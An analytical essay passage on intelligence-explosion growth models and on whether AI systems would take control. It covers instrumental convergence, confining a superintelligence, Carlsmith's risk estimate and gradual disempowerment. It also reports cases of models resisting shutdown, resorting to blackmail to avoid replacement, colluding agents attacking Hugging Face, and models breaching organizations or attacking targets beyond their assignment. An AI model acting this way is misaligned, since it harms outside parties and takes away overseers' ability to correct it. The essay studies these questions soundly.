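| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 3.4 years at r = 2 and 9.2 years at r = 1.2. When r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but progress slows down.

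Some well-known predictions of an explosion assume even faster growth than the top row of the table. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined computers doubling in speed two years after AI reached human level, again after one more year, again after six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed in four years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Both leave out any rise in the difficulty of research. In the table's terms, r would have to be infinite, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

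Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the explosion has to stop somewhere. If the limit is high, it makes little difference to the timing. At r = 2, all the doublings after the tenth would together take less than six weeks, so software that could improve a millionfold would reach its limit only weeks after software that could improve a thousandfold. A low limit matters much more. If only three doublings were possible, the process would end after about 2.2 years with software eight times as capable, and nobody knows whether that would amount to AI++. Chalmers thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be near the physical limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. That seems right about intelligence in general, but we can't infer from it how much further software could improve on a particular stock of chips.

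### Estimates of r, and the shortage of computing power

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this ratio the return to research and settle on a value of about 1. Each year, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling to about a third of its previous level, while the staff and chips of AI companies have been growing about threefold. A value of 1 is the borderline between progress that runs away and progress that slows down.

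The estimate is far from firm, because researchers disagree about how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from several groups. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, became three times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress, and found that it was slower in small models than in the largest ones. Whitfill and colleagues looked at the whole process of making a model, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did again in 2026. If research effort triples each year in every case, their figures imply very different values of r:

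| Estimate of software progress | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 | 1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 |
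| Ho, 2026, whole process | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 |

Estimates range from a rapid slowdown to a fast explosion. The higher figures are probably more relevant, since an AI researcher could work on every part of the process, but they are harder to measure. Ege Erdil and colleagues, and separately Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI), used historical data to estimate how much software progress helps produce further progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that these estimates imply no runaway progress unless another feedback loop is added, such as AI doing the research itself.

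AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. The reasoning above leaves this out by treating research effort as a single quantity. One estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training, rather than the final training of its models. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

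Suppose that a share s of research progress comes from thinking and the rest from computing used for experiments, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. If computing is fixed, progress speeds up only if r × s is greater than 1. Researchers' salaries have been about a third of the cost of developing a model. If s is also a third, r would have to be above 3, and no estimate in the table is that high.

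People who expect an explosion can answer that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them, and that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. This works if the results of small experiments carry over to large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress differs between small and large models, which suggests that the results sometimes don't carry over. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best ones, more efficient software doesn't let them run more tests.

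Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to learn more: companies could ask their research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

Like a shortage of chips, the need to do some work in order could hold up a large number of automated researchers. A team of any size can't design its next experiment until it has seen the result of the last one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell. According to the report's title, "parallelization constraints" could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

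### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants that AI will reach roughly human level and that general intelligence is a meaningful idea. He objects only to the assumption about growth. He gives five reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep up Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher.

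This argument is convincing but incomplete. A feedback loop can keep accelerating even when ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes that further improvements can need more work while progress speeds up in calendar time. In Thorstad's example of Moore's law, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or by about four doublings. That gives an r of around 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on better chips, without waiting for factories, progress would have exploded despite falling research productivity. The need for factories is a serious qualification, but it belongs with the discussion of bottlenecks.

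A single bottleneck can slow down a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories also take time to build. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the ingredients of AI progress aren't independent, since a company short of data can use computing power to produce more, or look for algorithms that need less. Another reader argued that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, as AI has done in becoming superhuman at chess and Go.

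Substitution of this kind surely happens, but it has limits. The examples of chess and Go don't establish much, because an AI can practise those games entirely inside a computer. Cunningham and colleagues make Thorstad's worry more precise by suggesting that AI may be able to improve only some parts of the training process, which would produce a temporary "growth spurt". If two necessary steps take equal amounts of computing and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and further gains depend on improving the other step.

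Thorstad next points to physical constraints. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the energy chips need can overheat them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These facts count heavily against arguments like Kurzweil's, which extend a hardware trend. They are a weaker objection to a software explosion, because the calculation with r already assumes that hardware doesn't improve. Chalmers also expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+, though he concedes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources.

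Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

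Whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking how much more research gets done when AI improves, which doesn't depend on the units used to measure intelligence. Thorstad's evidence shows that each further improvement takes much more computing than the last. That is important, but it doesn't settle how much research the improved system could do.

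His remaining reason, which he puts first, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Growth that looks explosive often flattens out. In 1960, a model of world population fitted to a period of accelerating growth predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026. Growth has slowed since then, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to assume that accelerating growth will continue indefinitely. However, a reader of Harris's summary argued that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, since we acquired science as a by-product of using tools and living in groups. If so, it would be strange for progress to stop soon after AI surpassed us.

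Much of the disagreement is about how much growth counts as a singularity. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, but he thinks they would build up over the many rounds needed for a gain of several orders of magnitude. Three or four rapid doublings, however, could greatly change the world while falling far short of the hypothesis he rejects. His paper is a strong answer to Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within days or months, and to Chalmers's single example. It gives much less reason to rule out an explosion that lasts a few years and then reaches a limit.

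### One project or the whole economy

Runaway progress, if it happens, might occur inside one company or across the whole world. Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find the few insights that allow an AI to improve itself, and that the AI could then go from unimpressive to overwhelming within weeks or even hours, before any rival caught up. He drew on evolution, noting that human brains follow much the same plan as chimpanzee brains and are a few times as large, yet people have built cities and rockets.

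Hanson thought ability consists mostly of separate improvements, too many for one team to make alone. Economic growth had sped up dramatically before, with farming and again with industry. Each time, the new methods spread through trade and imitation, and no single farm or factory took over the world. He expected thinking machines to speed up growth again, perhaps until the economy doubled in months or weeks, but with the growth shared among many firms that buy from and copy one another.

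Who is right depends heavily on the value of r. Suppose one company starts the loop six months before its rival, the two never learn from each other, and the first doubling takes each of them a year. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, its software is about thirty times as capable as its rival's if r is 2, but only about 2.6 times if r is 1.2. If r is 0.7, the lead has almost vanished. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires a high r as well as good secrecy.

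Cunningham and colleagues include both men's mechanisms in one framework. In one loop, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the software further. This loop can run within a single company on the chips it already owns. In other loops, capable AI earns money that buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. These loops are slower, but they can keep progress going when the first runs short of computing power. A single company's revenue can pay for such a loop too, so economic growth doesn't guarantee that the gains will be widely shared.

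AI has developed more as Hanson expected in that the best systems have needed enormous investment in chips and data, and several companies have stayed fairly close together. But Yudkowsky better predicted how these systems would acquire most of their knowledge, which came through general learning methods without anyone having to assemble it piece by piece. Neither fact settles the debate, which was about what happens once AI does the research.

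Hanson later made a different objection, that ordinary growth would eventually produce AI++ without an explosion. Average scores on intelligence tests, for example, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

Commenters on Harris's summary had a similar argument about history. One said that standard models of economic growth predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most tasks and firms can turn their output into more AI workers, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. A defender of Thorstad replied that his paper concerned a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that no one has seen sustained growth faster than exponential. Both sides agree that economic growth has sped up over the centuries, but the economy has never had a workforce that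 could copy itself, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if it did.

### AI in the companies' own research

By 2026 AI companies were using their models heavily in their own research, and most of the figures for how much this helps come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff reported that their own productivity had risen roughly fourfold, according to the company's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model. METR surveyed technical workers, who put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

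None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. A programmer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, particularly if writing code has become easier than thinking about it. People are also not very reliable judges of their own productivity, and AI companies profit from the impression that their products are powerful. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing the company uses rather than what it achieves. Cunningham and colleagues find the sizes of these figures hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

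AI has had mixed results in tests of its research ability. According to documents released with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, AI generally beats people at problems where the goal is to improve a clear number, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work. The models still do poorly at complicated debugging. Researchers have rated AI's ideas for new studies highly, but another team found that AI was weak both at judging what to study and at carrying out the work. These results suggest that a burst of progress in work that is easy to check is more likely than a general AI takeover of research.

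Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence into a test that measures AI's ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, a doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15% per point. Engineers' reports suggest that the gain since coding agents appeared has been closer to 9% per point, which makes research about 1.5 times as productive for each doubling of software efficiency. AI progress therefore does speed up AI research, but not enough to keep accelerating without more people and chips. The researchers stress that the gain per point has been rising, so this could change soon.

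Their conclusion depends heavily on r. If software really became ten times as efficient each year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the 9% gain would already exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster than that lately, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, and faster growth in effort would lower r again. Because one disputed input can reverse the result, the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining whether an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI, which would narrow the uncertainty considerably.

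The possibility now gets attention well beyond the circle that used to discuss it. Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz all co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their interest shows that people who build these systems and people who study them from outside consider the question worth asking. It is weaker evidence about the answer, because several of them work for companies with a stake in it and expertise in machine learning isn't enough to know the value of r.

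An explosion might also be narrower than Good imagined. Chalmers pointed out that runaway growth in programming ability matters to the rest of us only to the extent that other abilities rise with it, and he thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise than the capacity to be happy. Cunningham and colleagues build the same distinction into their model, in which the loop needs only the skills that make AI training more efficient. Those skills are unusually easy for a computer to check. AI could become vastly better at them while improving at an ordinary pace in medicine, business or politics, where data are scarcer and results take longer to arrive.

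## Would the AIs take control?

In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In the passage that Transpolitica reprints, he concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He didn't explain how, but he referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel, in which a writer warns that machines are turning from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. So Turing was probably not thinking of an armed uprising.

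"Taking control" can mean that AIs seize power while people try to stop them, or that people gradually hand over decisions because AIs decide better or more cheaply, until nobody can take those decisions back. Some writers also use the phrase for a small group that uses AI to rule everyone else. That is a serious danger but a different one, because people would still be making the decisions, and solving alignment wouldn't remove it.

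### The comparison with other species

Vinge made an earlier version of Wood's comparison with the species that humans now dominate, using it to argue against Good's hope for a docile machine. He wrote that a machine as intelligent as Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls this kind of argument suggestive but "far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes largely from groups of people who inherit knowledge and tools. This is only partly reassuring, because AIs could also work in groups and use technology.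 Carlsmith thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI.

The comparison with gorillas is also little help in judging what AIs would want. People destroyed gorillas' forests for timber and farmland, not to rule gorillas, and some people now spend a lot of money protecting the gorillas that are left. Superior ability may determine who makes the decisions, but what they decide depends on their goals. To conclude that more capable AIs would take over, we need some reason to think that AIs with many different goals would all find power over people useful.

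### Why almost any goal might lead to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot that only plays chess would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. In his talk on the same paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would do these things without malice or fear of death, because it can't win games while switched off and would win more of them with more computing power.

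Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper that contains his orthogonality thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom claims that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, resources, better technology, better thinking and the preservation of the agent's present final goals. He includes the last because an agent whose goals change will probably stop working towards the old ones. Bostrom thinks that for software that can easily copy itself, preserving goals matters more than the survival of any particular copy.

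Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved a mathematical form of the thesis. In a wide class of environments, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards states that leave the agent with more power. A simple case shows roughly why. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that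 it prefers to stay on.

Several philosophers think this falls well short of predicting a takeover. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take and would probably fail. A superintelligent robot whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

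People sometimes answer that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes we know something about what the AI wants. He seems only half right, because although some costs do depend on desires, the probability of failure depends largely on ability and would fall as the AI became more capable.

Gallow then supposes that an AI's desires are random and works out what it would probably choose. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The biases he does find are modest, because he counts an AI as biased towards one of four options, for example, if it would choose that option with a probability above 25%, which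 may still be well below half. Keeping options open is different from seeking power over people, though the two can overlap, as they do when the alternative is shutdown.

His model may understate the danger because it treats how much an AI wants one future as independent of how much it wants any other, whereas real goals usually cover many similar futures. An AI that wants paperclips will value thousands of slightly different futures full of paperclips, and metal and energy help bring about nearly all of them. But the same point counts against the simple argument about ten outcomes, and developers don't pick an AI's goals at random in any case.

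Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If this is correct, a perfectly rational AI might let its developers correct its goals, which would remove one of the main reasons to think mistakes would be permanent. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

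Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

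Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anybody wants to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just unrealistic. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but he thinks most of the usual arguments support only the first.

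The usual way to fill the gap is to say that AIs will be misaligned and so won't have such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be willing to disempower humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about that harm, or care so much about something else that the gain outweighed the harm. Known failures are much smaller. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects models with a broad knowledge of human affairs to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly,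 and then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

His distinction between the three claims is useful, but the experiment is open to MIRI's objection that a model can pass an ethics test without holding the values.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that a nation-state may seek power without trying to obliterate all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. AIs might do the same. But states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a far more capable AI might not have to worry about retaliation from people.

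Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He proves that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know something about its goals. For example, whether an AI would gain more useful power from controlling a bank or a laboratory depends on whether it wants to buy things or make discoveries. This difficulty largely disappears if the AI has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could satisfy almost any goal.

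If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of the very capable systems that people fear than to that of the limited systems researchers can test. A weak system's good behaviour would then be poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well, even if both have the same goals. Tarsney defends only this part of the case for danger. He thinks it is unclear whether the tendencies that instrumental convergence predicts will be hard to eliminate.

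### Could people keep a superintelligence confined?

One precaution against an AI misusing power is to give it none. Vinge reports that Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could confine superhuman devices and safely use their results after examining them. Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over several years of the prisoner's time.

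At that speed, even a weakly superhuman prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of its guards' time. It would have decades to plan its next request while they met to discuss a suspicious one.

Time to think isn't enough by itself, however. A prisoner who knows nothing about the guards or the lock may learn little more in a thousand years than in one, because finding out requires contact with the outside. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest when people want a lot of help from the machine. A machine that nobody consults is easy to confine but useless. Once people ask it important questions, it affects the world through those who act on its answers. Checking the answers might be enough for a mathematical proof, but a business plan or a new drug would be much harder to check. Vinge also assumes that the machine wants to get out, which Gallow and Thorstad dispute.

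Another possibility is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. This may not always hold in a market, because customers often pay more for a reliable product, and an AI that keeps to its instructions is more useful for most purposes than one that doesn't. The argument is more convincing for an arms race, in which each side may accept an unreliable weapon rather than go without.

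In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticizes most studies for picturing superintelligence as a single rational agent with its own goals, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He instead pictures a large collection of services, each of which does a particular kind of work, such as AI research. The collection could include agents, but they would have limited tasks. Society might then have superintelligent abilities without any one system having both the ability and the motive to take over.

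In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, his restatement after the arrival of large language models, he accepts that in a world of such services, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". In his model, people have more tools to defend themselves and a reason not to build a single all-purpose agent, but someone could still build one.

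### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to quantify the danger by dividing it into six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

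He concentrates on systems that seek power because other failures are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI with the wrong objectives might also try to spread and to defeat the people containing it.

He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
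| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

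The product is about 5%. Carlsmith was unsure about the third claim partly because developers might be able to train out any power-seeking they can observe, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. But companies under pressure might knowingly release a system they had doubts about. He gave the fifth claim only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is far short of the end of human control, and people would have had plenty of warning by then.

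In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the individual claims, but modest changes are enough to produce a figure like that. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points brings the total to 12%. Someone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 already show that the first two claims are true can put both at 100%, which brings the total to about 10% without any change of opinion about how hard alignment is.

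Yudkowsky has a name for what he thinks is wrong with estimates of this kind, the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". If people divide an event into enough stages and hesitate to call any of them nearly certain, they can make almost anything look improbable. Ten stages at 80% each come to only 11%. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and describes three ways in which his method might mislead:

- It is hard to imagine properly that the earlier claims have come true. In a world where AIs that sought power had already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards would have failed, and 40% for what follows might look too low.
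- The answer may depend on how many stages the argument has. As a check, he reduced the six to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits that the check is weak because he had become used to the longer version.
- A catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims were false. Someone might build such systems out of curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. Strictly, 5% is therefore a lower limit on his own assumptions, and he would add a point or two to allow for such cases.

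He also had doubts in the other direction. The story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and predictions of that sort are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. When he tried low and high figures for each claim, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%.

The 5% estimate helps show where people disagree, but the range is too wide for it to be much use as a forecast. MIRI would call the third, fourth and fifth claims nearly certain. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for the third and fourth rely on a version of instrumental convergence that nobody has established. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the first two and still expect people to keep such systems from gaining power.

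### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out the possibility that people lose control without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen because economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, companies and governments will need people less and face less pressure to treat them well.

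The process could begin with firms replacing workers because AI is cheaper. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, so producers have less reason to care what ordinary people want to buy. Governments come to depend more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from workers, and machines take over more of their administration and policing, so protests and strikes have less effect. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and more people turn to it for company. Anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors, and each change reinforces the others. For example, companies that grow rich on AI can influence laws that affect how fast other companies replace their workers.

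This account could be true even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The argument therefore depends little on the debate about instrumental convergence, and it is much closer to the danger in Butler's novel. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption is also more relevant here than to a sudden seizure of power. People would have time to notice a handover that took fifty years, though it may be harder to organize against than an obvious attack.

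One objection is that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Citizens who saw their wages disappearing could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. But votes count because officials and soldiers carry out the results, and it is less clear what would protect elections if machines did both jobs for whoever controlled them. Countries that live on oil offer some evidence. Many of their governments are not very responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that people who lose economic importance risk losing power but don't always lose it, and that the institutions they already have make a difference.

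Carlsmith says that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, especially if they turn out to be conscious, provided that people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a series of small choices that each make sense to the person making them but add up to a result nobody chose.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 researchers could test some of these ideas on working models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. This closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot. But *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) found that the resistance disappeared in the models tested once the instructions made clear that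 allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. The models seem to have been trying too hard to complete their work, since a general wish to survive would not have disappeared so easily.

Anthropic's experiments on how models respond to the threat of replacement are more troubling. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested sixteen models from several companies in fictional workplaces. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful action, including blackmail, when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers had deliberately left the models few good options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The results show that models that usually behave well can do serious harm under pressure, but not how often that pressure would arise.

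The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. It added that they were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying to understand how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that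 its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since found similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's Astra model, with some of its safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Two models are too few to show a trend, and the version of Astra tested differs from what the public gets. Still, the more capable model went beyond its assignment more often, and one would expect the opposite if capability reliably brought better judgement about limits.

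These cases are good evidence for the second of Thorstad's three claims, at least for some agents in some situations. The agents in the July attack pursued information and access as means to an end, without anyone telling them to. The attack also weakens Drexler's hope that limited tasks will keep agents harmless, because these agents had a limited task and still worked together against an outside company. It also makes GPT-4o's sensible answer about tumours less reassuring, since newer models can presumably explain what is wrong with hacking too.

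They are much weaker evidence for the third claim. An agent can break a rule to finish its work without having a lasting drive for power, much as an employee can forge a signature to meet a deadline without planning to take over the firm. Stronger evidence of such a drive would be a system that kept gathering access after its task was over, sought the same kinds of power across unrelated tasks, or saved up resources it had no present use for. METR interprets the July agents' behavior as an attempt to do well in an evaluation. Carlsmith warns that an AI with long-term aims might behave well for years because rebelling early would be too risky, so the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a system is safe.

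The distinction may also become less important as people give AIs longer tasks. An agent with an hour to solve a puzzle has no use for influence next year, but one told to make a company grow for ten years has a reason, throughout that time, to protect itself from shutdown, build up resources and weaken anybody who might interfere. It wouldn't need any motive beyond the one its owner gave it. If it were willing to break rules to succeed, as the agents in July were, its behaviour could be hard to tell apart from that of an AI with a lasting drive for power.

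## Can people change the outcome?

Someone who shares all the singularitarians' fears about AI could still see no point in acting if they think the outcome is fixed. Vinge came close to this view. He believed that nobody could prevent the singularity, but that people could influence how it began.

### The argument from competition

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. A government that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

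This is convincing for ordinary automation, where whoever gets ahead gains. It is less convincing if governments think the machine may destroy them, because a machine that destroys its owner gives no advantage. Suppose two countries each value winning the race at 10, a shared halt at 6, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and both think that any race will end in catastrophe with probability r. If one country races, the other does better by racing too, since holding back would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. But if one country holds back, racing alone is worth 10(1 − r) − 100r to the other, which is less than the 6 it would get from a shared halt once r is above about 3.6%.

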